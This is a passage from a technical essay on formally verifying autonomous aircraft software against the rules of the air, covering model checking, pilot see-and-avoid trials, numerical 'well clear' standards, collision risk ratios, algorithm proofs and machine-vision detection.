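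These checks were for an aircraft with perfect sensors. Webster and colleagues also used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to model a sensor that misses 5% of head-on aircraft. The probability that the aircraft always took avoiding action when it should was 87%, lower than the sensor's 95% detection rate. This is probably because a flight can include several encounters, and the aircraft fails if the sensor misses any of them (for three encounters, 95% cubed is about 86%). The 5% was an example, but the method produces a failure probability that a regulator could compare with a limit such as one in a billion.

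### The 23 properties

By 2014, Webster and colleagues had 23 properties, of which eight came from the rules of the air and 15 from airmanship.

| Subject | Number | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: avoiding collisions | 3 | Enter its avoidance phase after an intruder alert |
| Rules: clearance | 1 | Believe it has clearance when it taxies, lines up or takes off |
| Rules: 500 and 1,000 feet | 3 | Enter its avoidance phase after a distance alert, or (in one version) keep an actual distance |
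| Rules: weather | 1 | Stay on the ramp if it cannot radio a destination in controlled airspace that has poor visibility or low cloud |
| Airmanship: attention | 7 | Keep polling each subsystem |
| Airmanship: mission | 2 | Pursue the mission until it is complete, then stop |
| Airmanship: fuel | 4 | Have a fuel reading before taxiing, cruising and approaching, and delete old readings |
| Airmanship: airspace closures | 2 | Divert after a notice of closed airspace |

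One mission property requires the agent to stop pursuing a mission once it is complete. The researchers remark that a human pilot doesn't need to be told this, but software does. The other mission property forbids the agent to drop its goal before the mission is complete, even if the mission has become impossible. The researchers admit that this is strict. It is also questionable airmanship, because a competent pilot would abandon an impossible mission.

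The weather formula is stricter than the law, which forbids a pilot to begin the flight in those conditions. The formula requires the agent to stay on the ramp forever once it has seen a bad forecast, whereas a pilot would wait an hour and check the forecast again.

### Three legal duties in one formula

The collision-avoidance properties come from three different duties. Pilots approaching head-on must turn right. The commander must "take all possible measures" to avoid a collision, even with a clearance from air traffic control. And nobody may fly so close to another aircraft as to create a danger of collision. The researchers translated all three as

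□ (B(intruder) → ◇ B(avoidance_phase))

Whenever the agent believes an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it is in its avoidance phase.

This formula does not include turning right. The 2011 version did, but by 2014 the Planner set the direction, and the researchers assumed it would be correct. An agent with a Planner that always turned left would still pass.

The formula narrows "all possible measures" too. The researchers argue that it is enough because, in their design, entering the avoidance phase is the Executive's only possible response to an intruder. But this makes the legal duty depend on the design. A pilot might also slow down or radio the other aircraft, and by their argument the duty would be lighter for an aircraft built without a radio. The formula requires nothing until the agent believes there is an intruder, even though the duty not to create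 a danger applies before any alert.

Both halves of the formula concern beliefs. If the sensor is broken and never reports anything, the agent never believes there is an intruder, and the formula holds even on flights that end in a collision. The agent may also believe that it is avoiding an intruder while a jammed control keeps the aircraft flying straight ahead. A guarantee about the aircraft would have to cover this whole chain:

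aircraft nearby → sensor reports it → agent decides to avoid it → Planner finds a safe route → controls fly the route

The check covers only the link from the report to the decision. The researchers state the other links as assumptions beside the formulas. That seems fair for the flight controls, which engineers already know how to certify. It is less convincing for the sensor and the Planner, because spotting other aircraft and finding a way around them are also parts of the pilot's job. In the simulator that Cameron and colleagues describe, the detect-and-avoid function received the exact position and heading of all other traffic. They warn that realistic measurement errors could lead to many different outcomes.

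"Eventually" also sets no deadline. Two aircraft 20,000 feet apart, flying towards each other at 100 knots each, will meet in about a minute. An agent that took two minutes to react would still satisfy the formula, because the model does not include positions or end the flight when the aircraft meet. An agent that entered the avoidance phase and left it at the next step would also satisfy it. The real agent probably reacts within a polling cycle or two, but the formula does not require it to. Webster and colleagues recognised the difficulty in another rule, which requires aircraft to leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible" after landing. They suggested using a model checker that can handle time limits, such as "within five seconds".

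The first translations of the minimum-distance rules kept the distances only in the names of alerts. The 500-foot formula starts from an alert called alert500, and the 1,000-foot formula is identical except that it starts from alert1000. The agent would still pass if the sensor raised alert500 at 50 feet.

### Attention as polling

One airmanship requirement is that the commander "must pay attention to fuel levels". The researchers translated it as

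□ ◇ B(polled(fuel))

which means that, at every point in the flight, the agent will poll the fuel sensor at some later time. The agent regularly erases its record of having polled, so it cannot satisfy the formula by polling once.

This property excludes a real fault, in which the agent gets stuck waiting for one subsystem and never checks the others again. People do something similar when they fixate on one instrument. But an agent could satisfy the property by polling the fuel sensor once an hour and ignoring the reading. Paying attention to fuel also means noticing that the level is dropping too fast and acting on it.

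Three more formulas require the agent to hold a belief about its fuel level before it starts to taxi, cruise or approach. Any level satisfies them, so they would allow an agent to set off believing that its tank was empty. The Planner attaches a fuel figure to each route, so an engineer could require the believed level to exceed that figure by some reserve, but somebody would have to choose the reserve.

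The formula on airspace closures has a different weakness. The experts required the agent to replan any route that a closure affects, but the formula requires it to divert after every notice it receives. This works because the subsystem for airspace notices passes on only those that affect the route. As with the direction of the avoiding turn, the formula leaves the judgement to a component that the researchers assume is correct.

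### The 500-foot experiment

For one of the 23 properties, Webster and colleagues checked a specific distance, 500 feet. They took it from a low-flying rule that forbids flying within 500 feet of "any person, vessel, vehicle or structure". The rule about other aircraft refers only to a danger of collision and gives no distance. They state that they assumed 500 feet would also be the minimum safe distance from another aircraft.

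They started with a simulated flight in which the unmanned aircraft met a single intruder head-on. Both stayed at a constant altitude, and the intruder flew straight on without reacting. The unmanned aircraft turned right, passed it, and turned back towards its route. The researchers noted the headings and timing, then rebuilt the encounter as a simple model inside the checker, with a version of the agent cut down to the plans it needed. The formula was

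□ ¬B(separation_unsafe)

The model adds this belief exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet. This solves the problem of beliefs and facts, at least within the model, because an agent with a broken sensor would now fail.

In the first run, the sensor detected the intruder at a range of 20,000 feet. The researchers then ran the checker on sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, about a thousand cases, and the formula held in each.

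However, at a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the checker's model but within 820 feet in the flight simulation. The results differed partly because the modelled aircraft changed its heading by 10.6 degrees instantly. When the researchers added the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second to the model, its figure fell to 929 feet, and the formula still held for the whole set of ranges. They suggest that the remaining 109 feet may be due to the time the aircraft needs to roll into a turn.

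The error did no harm here, but it easily could have. Webster and colleagues report a minimum separation of 944 feet at a range of 16,700 feet in the first model, which makes separation almost exactly proportional to range. If that pattern continued, the first model would keep the aircraft at least 500 feet apart down to a range of about 8,900 feet. If the differences between the versions also stayed the same at every range, separation would fall below 500 feet at ranges under about 12,400 feet in the revised model and about 14,300 feet in the flight simulation. On these rough figures, checking the first model at a range of 10,000 feet would have "proved" that the aircraft obeys the rule, although the aircraft would have broken the rule in the simulator.

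This may have been little more than testing, since a single sensor range gives only one run to examine. The researchers acknowledge the resemblance, but reply that the checker tests the formula at every step and shows how any failure came about. A simulator that logged the distance at every step would do almost as well, and engineers could run it a thousand times with different ranges. Model checking is most useful when a program has many branches, and here only the sensor range varied.

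### Physical detail and coverage

The researchers point out that they could also have varied the intruder's speed, heading and starting point, but the number of cases grows quickly. A thousand sensor ranges, 360 headings and 100 speeds give 36 million encounters, even with only one intruder at the same altitude.

The model without distances has the opposite strengths. Its sensor gives a yes or a no at each poll, and the checker tries both. A pass therefore applies to encounters at any speed or angle, because each of them reaches the agent only as a sequence of yeses and noes. A failure may be a false alarm, since the checker also tries sequences that could never happen, such as one in which an intruder appears and vanishes at every other poll.

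Adding geometry makes the model more realistic and lets the engineer ask about distances, but it can also make the check less thorough. If no intruder in the model approaches head-on, the sensor never raises an alert, and the checker never examines the agent's avoidance plans. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

That is good advice for finding faults, but the results do not prove that the aircraft avoids collisions. The simple model shows that the agent always reacts to an alert. The geometric model shows that its reaction is sufficient in about a thousand very similar encounters, but not whether it is sufficient in any others.

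Engineers can sometimes avoid listing cases by proving a general statement about the geometry. The Liverpool researchers cite a 2009 proof by Platzer and Clarke, who used a proof assistant, a program that helps build and check proofs, to show that a roundabout-like avoidance manoeuvre is always free of collisions. The proof covers infinitely many encounters, but it requires both aircraft to fly the manoeuvre, and the intruder in the Liverpool experiment took no avoiding action.

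### The fuel reading that the agent kept

The best evidence for the method is that it found an error nobody had planted. One property required the agent to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level, so that old readings would not build up. After test flights in the simulator, the researchers ran the checker, and in under six minutes it found a run that broke this property. In that run, the agent landed at Sumburgh and returned to the ramp with a fuel reading still in its database.

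The researchers traced the fault to the agent's plans. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in the flight but deleted only two of the readings, keeping the one it had used to plan its taxi at the start of the mission. With two readings in its database, the agent might use the wrong one and approve a route for which it did not have enough fuel. The left-over reading came from before take-off, when the tank was fullest, so using it would have made the agent overestimate its fuel. The researchers added one deletion to one plan, and the agent then passed.

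The simulated flights had missed this because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. To expose the fault, a tester would have had to send the aircraft towards Sumburgh with too little fuel to land there. The checker could detect the fault without a fuel shortage because it checked for the left-over reading rather than its consequences.

But the model checker found the old fuel reading only because someone had thought to write a property forbidding it. That property came from knowing how the program stores its beliefs. An interview about good flying is unlikely to produce it, since pilots don't need to be told to disregard old fuel readings. The property is also too weak, because an agent could eventually delete each reading and still hold two at once for a while. A formula that forbade two different fuel readings at the same time would address the danger directly.

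### How much the researchers claimed

The 2012 paper makes the strongest claim, that the earlier work showed how model checking can "demonstrate human equivalence" by verifying small subsets of the rules. The first paper warns that obeying the rules of the air is not sufficient evidence for certification. The 2014 paper calls its approach a proof of concept for generating certification evidence, and claims to establish equivalence to a human pilot only "to a limited extent". It assumes that the requirements are known and that the formulas translate them accurately, and says that Agent JPF would need a rigorous assessment before a regulator could accept its results.

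The careful claim is justified because the check showed that, for every sequence of messages in the model, the agent takes off only when it believes it has clearance. Test flights could never show this, and a regulator deciding whether to trust the software would want to know it. The approach could also cover more of the rules. In 2012 Liu, a master's student at Liverpool, translated sixty of them into LTL but did not check an aircraft against them.

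The researchers checked the agent against a few rules and parts of some of the pilot's tasks, which is far less than human equivalence requires. They did not compare the agent's decisions with a pilot's, and an agent could pass all 23 checks and still choose a foolish place to divert to. Webster and colleagues also assume that a remote pilot can take control at any time, so their aircraft would not be autonomous under the UK's present definition.

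### Model checking NASA's ICAROUS

More recent work has applied model checking to software that engineers were already using. *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (Humphrey and Muñoz, 2024) examines ICAROUS, a NASA prototype with separate modules for tasks such as avoiding traffic and staying within a permitted area. One module, Cognition, decides what the aircraft should do next. It has handlers for jobs such as taking off, following the flight plan and landing. Each handler has a trigger condition, and if several conditions are true, Cognition runs the highest-priority handler.

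The handler that should have started the flight plan after take-off never ran. The developers had worked around this by adding code to run it manually, but they didn't know the cause. Humphrey and Muñoz built a Spin model of Cognition, the guidance module, and the simulation software. They left out positions and distances, fixed the length of the flight plan, and let the aircraft take one to three steps to reach each waypoint.

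In the first version of the model, the flight never ended. Spin found that the handler was waiting for the mission's status to change to "flight", and that no part of the program ever made that change. Once the researchers had added the change, the handler ran, but it sent the flight plan again and again. They wanted it to do so exactly once:

◇ (count = 1) ∧ □ (count ≤ 1)

This formula failed until the researchers rearranged the handler's steps. Spin then showed that when the landing handler took over, Cognition marked the flight-plan handler as finished without running its closing step. The researchers fixed this too, and the fourth version passed.

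The researchers made the same changes in an experimental copy of the real program, which then passed 43 of the development team's 44 tests. The failed test involved the Traffic Monitor, a module they had left out of the model, and they had not yet found the cause.

Spin could not finish checking that the aircraft reaches all its waypoints in the right order, even with much more memory, so Humphrey and Muñoz checked only the last two waypoints. In the worst case, the time needed to check a formula grows exponentially with the number of "always", "eventually" and similar operators in it. Their model was also relatively easy to check because its modules ran one after another. In the version of ICAROUS for real aircraft, the modules run at the same time and can exchange messages in many different orders, which sometimes makes tests fail. Humphrey and Muñoz chose Spin with this version in mind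 and planned to model it later.

Their formulas state what the designers wanted the program to do, such as sending the flight plan once or not landing before the last waypoint, and none refers to a human pilot or a rule of the air. Such requirements are much easier to write exactly than "all possible measures", and checking them uncovered real faults, as it did with the fuel reading in Liverpool. However, they do not specify how the aircraft should behave around other traffic. In ICAROUS that depends on the Traffic Monitor, which predicts when the aircraft is about to stop being "well clear" of another. It can do so only because engineers have defined that term numerically.

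## From "see and avoid" to numerical separation standards

The US right-of-way rules and the CAA's SERA.3210 set no minimum distance between aircraft, so pilots must decide how far away is far enough. Section 91.113 of the US flight rules, in eCFR's *Right-of-way rules*, requires everyone who operates an aircraft to keep watch, when the weather permits, "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". Like SERA.3210, it lets a pilot who must give way cross the other aircraft's path only if "well clear". eCFR's *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules* requires small drones in the United States to give way to every aircraft, and the test is again "well clear".

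Standards committees have since set numerical separation distances for unmanned aircraft. No other part of a pilot's job has been taken as far from a legal phrase towards a property that can be checked. There is also unusually good evidence on how well pilots see and avoid other aircraft.

### How well pilots see other aircraft

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested this in 1986 (Andrews, 1991, *Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition*). It recruited 24 general aviation pilots for what its notices called a study of workload. Each pilot flew a cross-country route of about 45 minutes with a safety pilot alongside. Three times during the flight, a Cessna approached on a near-collision course and passed with 500 feet of vertical separation. The researchers asked the pilots to call out any traffic they saw, but did not tell them that another aircraft would intercept them. Only two pilots guessed, both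 after their third encounter.

The pilots saw the Cessna in 36 of 64 encounters (56%). In half of those sightings, it was less than about 6,000 feet away. At 250 knots, a common closing speed in the trial, the aircraft would close that distance in 14 seconds. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to recognise the danger, choose a turn and get the aircraft turning, so in about half of the sightings the pilot had at most a second or two to spare. The pilots may have looked harder than usual because they knew the safety pilot would report on them, although some had extra work because the aircraft was unfamiliar.

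Andrews fitted the results to a model of the probability per second, λ, that a pilot spots another aircraft:

λ = β · (A / r²) · e^(−2.996 r/R)

Here A is the visible area of the other aircraft, r is its distance, and R is the visibility. A/r² measures how big the aircraft looks. The exponential reduces the contrast between aircraft and sky with distance, to 5% when r equals R. β measures how effectively the pilot searches and can only be measured in flight trials. Andrews found β to be about 17,000, which gives a pilot in clear air a 3.2% chance per second of spotting an aircraft that shows 70 square feet at one nautical mile.

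In the model, the probability that a pilot sees another aircraft before a collision falls sharply as closing speed increases. With visibility of 20 nautical miles, the probability that the pilot has seen the same aircraft by 12 seconds before a collision is 85% if the two close at 120 knots, 33% at 240 knots and 14% at 360 knots.

Alerts have an even larger effect. In earlier trials, pilots had help from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry and which shows pilots where to look. Their β was about 140,000, eight times higher. If such an alert were on for the whole approach, the 33% in the 240-knot case would rise to about 96%. A requirement to see traffic as well as a pilot does must therefore specify whether the pilot has alerts.

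Newer trials give a lower figure for pilots without them. *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) draws on flights by 137 pilots from a university flying school. The report comes from ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, and still awaits FAA review. It found that pilots who slowly overtook another light aircraft saw it in 55 of 60 encounters. Pilots saw a helicopter in only 33 of 79 encounters, including 6 of the 24 where it approached head-on. Those who saw it head-on did so at an average distance of about 2,700 feet. At the average closing speed of 110 knots, a pilot who took 12 seconds to react would have begun to turn about 500 feet from the helicopter.

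ASSURE's combined value for β was 2,859, about a sixth of the 1986 figure. In the 240-knot example, this would cut the probability of a timely sighting from 33% to about 6%. The difference may reflect the studies' methods and participants rather than a decline in how well pilots look out. Andrews counted only the time that the target spent roughly ahead of the pilot, whereas ASSURE counted a field of view from 120 degrees left to 80 degrees right, much of which pilots seldom scan. Using eye-tracking glasses, ASSURE also found that less experienced pilots searched a narrower area, and many of its pilots were students.

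In a 1991 review, Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation concluded that see and avoid without alerts has a limited place as a last resort at low closing speeds, but is too unreliable for a bigger role. Even a diligent pilot can miss another aircraft, partly because the cockpit blocks some of the view, and partly because an aircraft on a straight collision course stays at the same angle from the pilot's view and hardly moves across the windscreen until it is very close.

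### Putting numbers on "well clear"

In 2017 RTCA, an American standards organisation, published DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid systems on larger unmanned aircraft, and it issued edition C in 2022. ASTM's F3442 covers smaller drones, and ASSURE compared its own results with the 2023 edition. Both standards treat "well clear" as a boundary around the aircraft. That boundary encloses a much smaller volume, the near mid-air collision (NMAC) volume. Entering it is used as a proxy for a collision because real collisions are too rare to study.

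| Volume | Horizontal | Vertical | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-365, away from airports | 4,000 ft | 450 ft | 35 seconds |
| DO-365, traffic that does not transmit its position | 2,200 ft | 450 ft | none |
| DO-365, near airports | 1,500 ft | 450 ft | none |
| F3442, small drones | 2,000 ft | 250 ft | none |
| NMAC | 500 ft | 100 ft | none |

An aircraft loses well clear only if it breaks the horizontal and vertical limits at the same time. An aircraft that passes 500 feet directly above another remains well clear under every row of the table.

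The time limit in the first row uses a quantity called modified tau, which RTCA took over from TCAS. If r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c the speed at which it is shrinking, and D the distance threshold, then

modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r · c)

Suppose two aircraft are 15,000 feet apart and closing at 400 feet per second, about 237 knots, and D is 4,000 feet. The top of the fraction is 225 million minus 16 million, or 209 million, and the bottom is 6 million. Modified tau is therefore 34.8 seconds, just under the limit of 35. If the aircraft are also within 450 feet of each other in height and would pass within 4,000 feet of each other, they have lost well clear even though they are almost three miles apart.

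On a head-on course, the modified tau of 34.8 seconds lies between the 27.5 seconds until the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and the 37.5 seconds until they meet, but it doesn't correspond to any particular event. Modified tau is used because the simple version, distance divided by closing speed, fails when one aircraft drifts slowly towards another. At 4,100 feet and 10 feet per second, the simple version gives 410 seconds, which makes the encounter seem far from urgent. Modified tau gives about 20 seconds, and it falls to zero at 4,000 feet however slowly the aircraft are closing.

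The boundary therefore grows with closing speed. In a direct approach, it lies at 4,000 feet when that speed is near zero, about 6,100 feet at 100 feet per second, and about 15,100 feet at 400 feet per second. This reflects pilots' instinct to allow more room for fast traffic.

These distances came from simulation and negotiation, however, and do not describe what pilots do. Researchers from US government bodies and MIT Lincoln Laboratory chose the DO-365 boundary by simulating encounters. For each candidate boundary, they estimated how often two aircraft that crossed it would go on to an NMAC if neither took any action. Somebody still had to decide what probability was acceptable. The researchers recommended a vertical limit of 700 feet, and the RTCA committee reduced it to 450 after the FAA objected. Aircraft often cruise 500 feet apart vertically under the normal rules, so a 700-foot limit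 would have classed ordinary traffic as conflicts. Lincoln Laboratory researchers later used similar simulations to recommend the small-drone boundary.

The 1986 trial shows how far these standards are from human performance. Andrews lists the distance at each sighting and the average closing speed. These figures imply that, if the aircraft had been at the same height, the pilot would have crossed the main DO-365 boundary and lost well clear before seeing the Cessna in 35 of the 36 sightings. The small-drone boundary is closer to what people can manage, since 33 of the sightings came when the Cessna was more than 2,000 feet away, though many of those pilots would have crossed the boundary before they finished reacting.

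### Encounter models and risk ratios

No detect-and-avoid system can keep its aircraft outside the boundary every time. A standard therefore also needs to limit how often the system may fail, and engineers measure this with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC with no avoidance)

A risk ratio of 0.3 means that the system prevents 70% of the NMACs that would happen if nobody did anything. Engineers calculate the same ratio for loss of well clear.

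Both probabilities come from simulation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory used large numbers of radar tracks to build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly. A program draws two aircraft from the model at random, with combinations of height, speed, turn and climb about as common as in real traffic, and puts them on course to pass close to each other. It simulates each encounter twice, once without any avoidance and once with the system switched on. In the 10,000-encounter set that ASSURE describes, 2,709 encounters ended in an NMAC when nobody reacted. A system with a risk ratio of 0.3 would reduce this to about 813.

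Most randomly chosen pairs of aircraft pass harmlessly, so Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, generated more close passes than chance would produce and gave each one less weight in the total. They also counted two kinds of failure separately. An unresolved NMAC happens with or without a manoeuvre, while an induced NMAC happens only because an aircraft manoeuvred. If 100 encounters would end in an NMAC without a system, and the system prevents 75 of them but causes 5 new ones, the unresolved ratio is 0.25, the induced ratio is 0.05, and the total is 0.30. The total alone does not show that the system caused some of the NMACs.

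F3442 limits the risk ratio to 0.30 for NMAC and 0.50 for loss of well clear when the crewed aircraft does not broadcast its position. When it does, the limits are 0.18 and 0.40.

These limits compare the risk with a system to the risk without one. Neither risk involves a human pilot, so 0.30 could be far better or far worse than a human would achieve. To find out, researchers have to simulate human pilots in the same kind of encounter and calculate their risk ratio. An ASTM committee agreed the 0.30 limit for the standard's 2020 edition, before Underhill and colleagues or ASSURE published such comparisons. Those comparisons served to check the limit afterwards.

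ASSURE used its measured β in a simulation of two light aircraft. When a simulated pilot saw the other aircraft, the pilot's own aircraft turned after a set delay.

| Case | Loss of well clear | NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot avoids, ordinary turn after 12 seconds | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Both pilots avoid, ordinary turn after 12 seconds | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Both pilots avoid, turn three times as tight after 6 seconds | 0.48 | 0.30 |
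| F3442 limit, no broadcast position | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A small drone should be compared with two pilots, because a crewed aircraft's pilot can rarely see the drone in time to help, so the drone has to do the work of both. Two pilots do better than one by roughly as much as we would expect if their failures were independent. If each alone fails to prevent 78% of near mid-air collisions (NMACs), together they fail to prevent 78% of 78%, or about 60%.

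On these figures, the F3442 limit requires performance about equal to that of two pilots who react quickly and turn hard, and much better than that of two who react normally. ASSURE concludes that its results support the limit, but they are less precise than they look. ASSURE attributes the table to its set of 10,000 encounters, yet every NMAC ratio in it is, to three decimal places, a multiple of 1/320. That fits a smaller set ASSURE also describes, in which 32 of 100 encounters led to an NMAC and each encounter was flown ten times. If the table does come from the smaller set, the pilots' ratio of 0.297 and the standard's 0.30 differ by a single simulated flight.

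Underhill and colleagues also simulated two pilots but got very different numbers, with NMAC risk ratios from 0.004 to 0.24 depending on the visibility and how well the pilots searched. All of these are better than F3442 requires. But the simulated pilots were unrealistically good. All the search values tried were higher than ASSURE's, and once a pilot had seen the other aircraft, a computer that knew that aircraft's exact position and speed worked out the manoeuvre. The researchers say that both choices make human pilots look better than they are, which they consider acceptable because it makes the comparison harder for the drone.

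They still concluded that the F3442 limit is safe enough, because a small drone is harder to hit. An NMAC between two crewed aircraft becomes an actual collision about 2.5% of the time. For a drone and a crewed aircraft, they use a figure between 0.06% and 0.1%. Multiplying by the risk ratios gives the probability of a collision in an encounter that would otherwise end in an NMAC:

- two pilots: between 0.0001 and 0.006
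- a drone that only just meets the limit: between 0.00018 and 0.0003

With the higher figure for the drone, two pilots would need a risk ratio below 0.012 to be safer than the drone. The simulated pilots reached that only in the most favourable conditions. The argument is sound for outcome equivalence, but most of the drone's advantage comes from its size rather than its skill. If the standard counted only near misses, the same drone would be worse than the simulated pilots in every condition.

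A risk ratio also depends on the mix of encounters in the simulation, just as an average accident rate depends on the share of emergencies. The ratio applies once two aircraft are already close, so an engineer also needs to know how often such encounters occur to calculate collisions per flight hour.

### What proof adds once the definition exists

Defining "well clear" lets engineers determine mathematically whether software detects every loss of it. NASA's DAIDALUS, a set of algorithms that serves as a reference implementation for DO-365, uses the positions and velocities of two aircraft to predict whether they will lose well clear, and calculates which headings, speeds and altitudes would prevent it. Its developers specified the core algorithms in PVS, a proof assistant, and used it to check their proofs.

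The definition suits this treatment. Let **r** and **v** again be the other aircraft's relative position and velocity, this time measured only horizontally. While the aircraft are closing, modified tau is at most 35 seconds exactly when

**r** · **r** + 35 (**r** · **v**) ≤ D²

If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, **r** becomes **r** + t**v** after t seconds, and the inequality becomes a quadratic in t. The software can solve it to find exactly when the violation begins, without stepping through the flight second by second. Two aircraft 20,000 feet apart at the same height, closing head-on at 400 feet per second, lose well clear after 12.3 seconds and regain it after 60 seconds, when they have passed each other and are 4,000 feet apart.

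The proof shows that the algorithm gives the right answer for every possible position and velocity, so nobody has to test it on a list of encounters, which is how the Liverpool researchers checked their 500-foot rule.

Its guarantee assumes that both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, which a glider near a ridge will not do. The software repeats the calculation as new data arrives, so it can detect a turn after it starts, but the proof does not guarantee that there will still be time to react. The basic theorem also assumes exact positions. It applies to a mathematical version of the algorithm that uses exact real numbers, while the program on the aircraft rounds its results. NASA compared the two on test cases, which provides good evidence that they agree but does not prove it.

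*Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) addresses the problem of inexact positions. It defines well clear as a cylinder without a time limit, and proves that two aircraft are well clear if their estimated separation exceeds the threshold by more than the error in the estimate. If the threshold is 2,000 feet and the errors add up to at most 300, the software must keep an estimated separation of 2,300 feet. The proof is short, but the limit on the error is hard to find. The researchers use a limit that the error exceeds only with some small probability, and they concede that this probability is hard to work out because errors from different sources may be related. They leave the designer to set it from data or by a cautious choice.

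Their system handles an aircraft that cannot easily change course, for example after an engine failure, by instructing the surrounding traffic to move. In more than 900 simulated forced landings among recorded traffic around Washington, D.C., it found workable instructions for all 575 conflicts and issued 93.5% of them early enough to meet DO-365's 35-second threshold. These results depend on the other aircraft receiving and following the instructions.

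ACAS X, the family of systems that the FAA developed to succeed TCAS, includes one version for larger unmanned aircraft and another for small ones. It is harder to verify because its advice comes from tables of scores rather than a formula like the one above, and nobody can confirm that such a table is safe by reading it. The designers used an optimisation program to score each possible manoeuvre in a huge number of situations, and the aircraft looks up the manoeuvre with the best score.

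In 2015, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published a way around this for the version that advises airline pilots to climb or descend. They used machine-checked proofs to establish the positions in which each piece of advice keeps the aircraft out of the NMAC volume. The proofs assume that the pilot responds within a fixed delay and with at least a certain vertical acceleration, and that the other aircraft keeps to the motion in the researchers' model. The researchers compared the proven-safe positions with the tables in the version then under development and found that the system gave advice outside them in some cases that simulated encounters might never have included.

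None of these proofs can show that a system meets a risk ratio of 0.30, because the ratio depends on how often real aircraft turn, how often sensors miss them and how late people react. A designer needs both a proof, which covers every encounter in which its assumptions hold, and an encounter model, which gives some idea of how often those assumptions fail.

Formal methods have also exposed gaps in requirements. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the requirements for a drone's collision-avoidance software in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches for counterexamples. The analyser found a case in which the software identified a threat and took no action. One requirement did not state when a manoeuvre should begin, and another did not state which of several threats to deal with first. A human reader would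 probably have filled in both gaps without noticing. After the researchers rewrote the requirements, the analyser found no more such cases, although it searched only those with up to five objects of each kind.

### Whether the numbers replace the pilot's duty

A pilot could fairly complain that these numerical standards have replaced "well clear" with a different concept, since pilots don't calculate modified tau and no court has held that two aircraft nearly three miles apart are too close. The phrase also now has several meanings, although the law does not define it differently for small and large drones. An aircraft that passes 3,000 feet from a small drone at the same height is well clear of it under F3442. If the drone were large enough to come under DO-365, the same pass would usually be a violation away from airports.

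The definition also omits part of the duty. It is symmetric, so if one aircraft has lost well clear of another, the other has also lost well clear of it. The right-of-way rules deliberately treat the two aircraft differently, requiring one pilot to give way and the other to hold course. Underhill and colleagues point out that if the aircraft with right of way has to manoeuvre to stay safe, the other has already failed to yield. The well-clear boundary does not identify which aircraft was at fault. Drone software could therefore satisfy both risk ratios and still turn left whenever it meets an aircraft head-on, which SERA.3210 forbids.

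Defenders of the standards can reply that the replacement is stricter than the original and testable. They are clearly right about testing. Two laboratories using the same encounter model and software should get the same risk ratio, whereas two examiners may disagree about whether a pilot passed well clear. Because the limits are public, critics can also dispute a particular number, as the FAA did with the 700-foot figure.

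Whether the standards are stricter than human performance depends on the comparison. The DO-365 boundary is much larger than the distance at which most pilots in the 1986 trial saw anything. For risk ratios, it depends on the pilot model, as ASSURE's ordinary pilots do much worse than the F3442 limit and Underhill's idealised pilots do better. ASSURE's model is probably more realistic for everyday flying, since its pilots did not know exactly what they were looking for and its simulation did not provide a computed escape route. But it relies on flying-school pilots over flat country in Mississippi, and its table may be based on only 32 near misses.

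A small drone may be unable to stay outside a strict separation boundary. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon Prime Air. If an aircraft does not broadcast its position, the company's drones can reliably detect it only at less than a kilometre, which leaves seconds to act. To avoid buildings and other drones, they are also allowed to move only a few tens of metres from their planned route. If an aircraft is heading straight for a drone, moving that far cannot keep the drone outside a boundary that extends 610 metres horizontally and 76 metres up and down.

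The Amazon researchers therefore aim to prevent collisions and treat the manoeuvre as a last resort, after route planning and coordination with other operators. Their better method accounts for uncertainty in the drone's measurements. A camera measures another aircraft's direction well but its distance badly, so most of the error lies in the plane that contains both flight paths. The drone moves at right angles to that plane, which helps even if the estimated distance is wrong. In simulation, this worked substantially better than steering away from the point where the other aircraft seemed likely to pass.

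The numerical standards supply the values for T, D and H that the formula for SERA.3210 needed before anyone could check it. DO-365 gives 35 seconds, 4,000 feet and 450 feet, although these values do not bind a court. The engineer must still write separate properties for who gives way and in which direction.

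## Comparing machine vision with human sight

To apply the formula for "well clear", an unmanned aircraft needs the positions and velocities of other aircraft. If they broadcast their positions, a radio receiver is enough. Otherwise the unmanned aircraft has to detect them itself, as a pilot does by eye. Many small drones have no room for radar, so engineers use cameras and a neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following hand-written rules.

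A complete specification for such a detector would be

f(x) = f\*(x) for every image x

where f(x) is the detector's answer and f\*(x) is the right answer. People can usually find the right answer by looking, but nobody can write down f\* as a rule about pixels. An aircraft seen from the side has wings and a tail, but one flying straight towards the camera from far away is a few grey pixels, and so is a bird. Nobody could list the answers either. For a black-and-white image of 1,224 by 1,024 pixels with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has about three million digits. The Dutch research institute TNO (2025) calls the missing link between concepts such as "pedestrian" and the pixels a "semantic gap".

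Hu, Salay and colleagues point out in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) that engineers use machine learning for vision because they cannot specify the task. Engineers can measure how often a detector agrees with people on a sample of labelled images, but this does not prove that it will agree with them on other images. The Liverpool researchers avoided the problem by assuming that the sensor was correct.

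### How much degradation people tolerate

Hu and colleagues degrade an image, for example by blurring it, and require the machine to tolerate any change that does not affect people's answers. They do not try to define what a car or an aircraft looks like.

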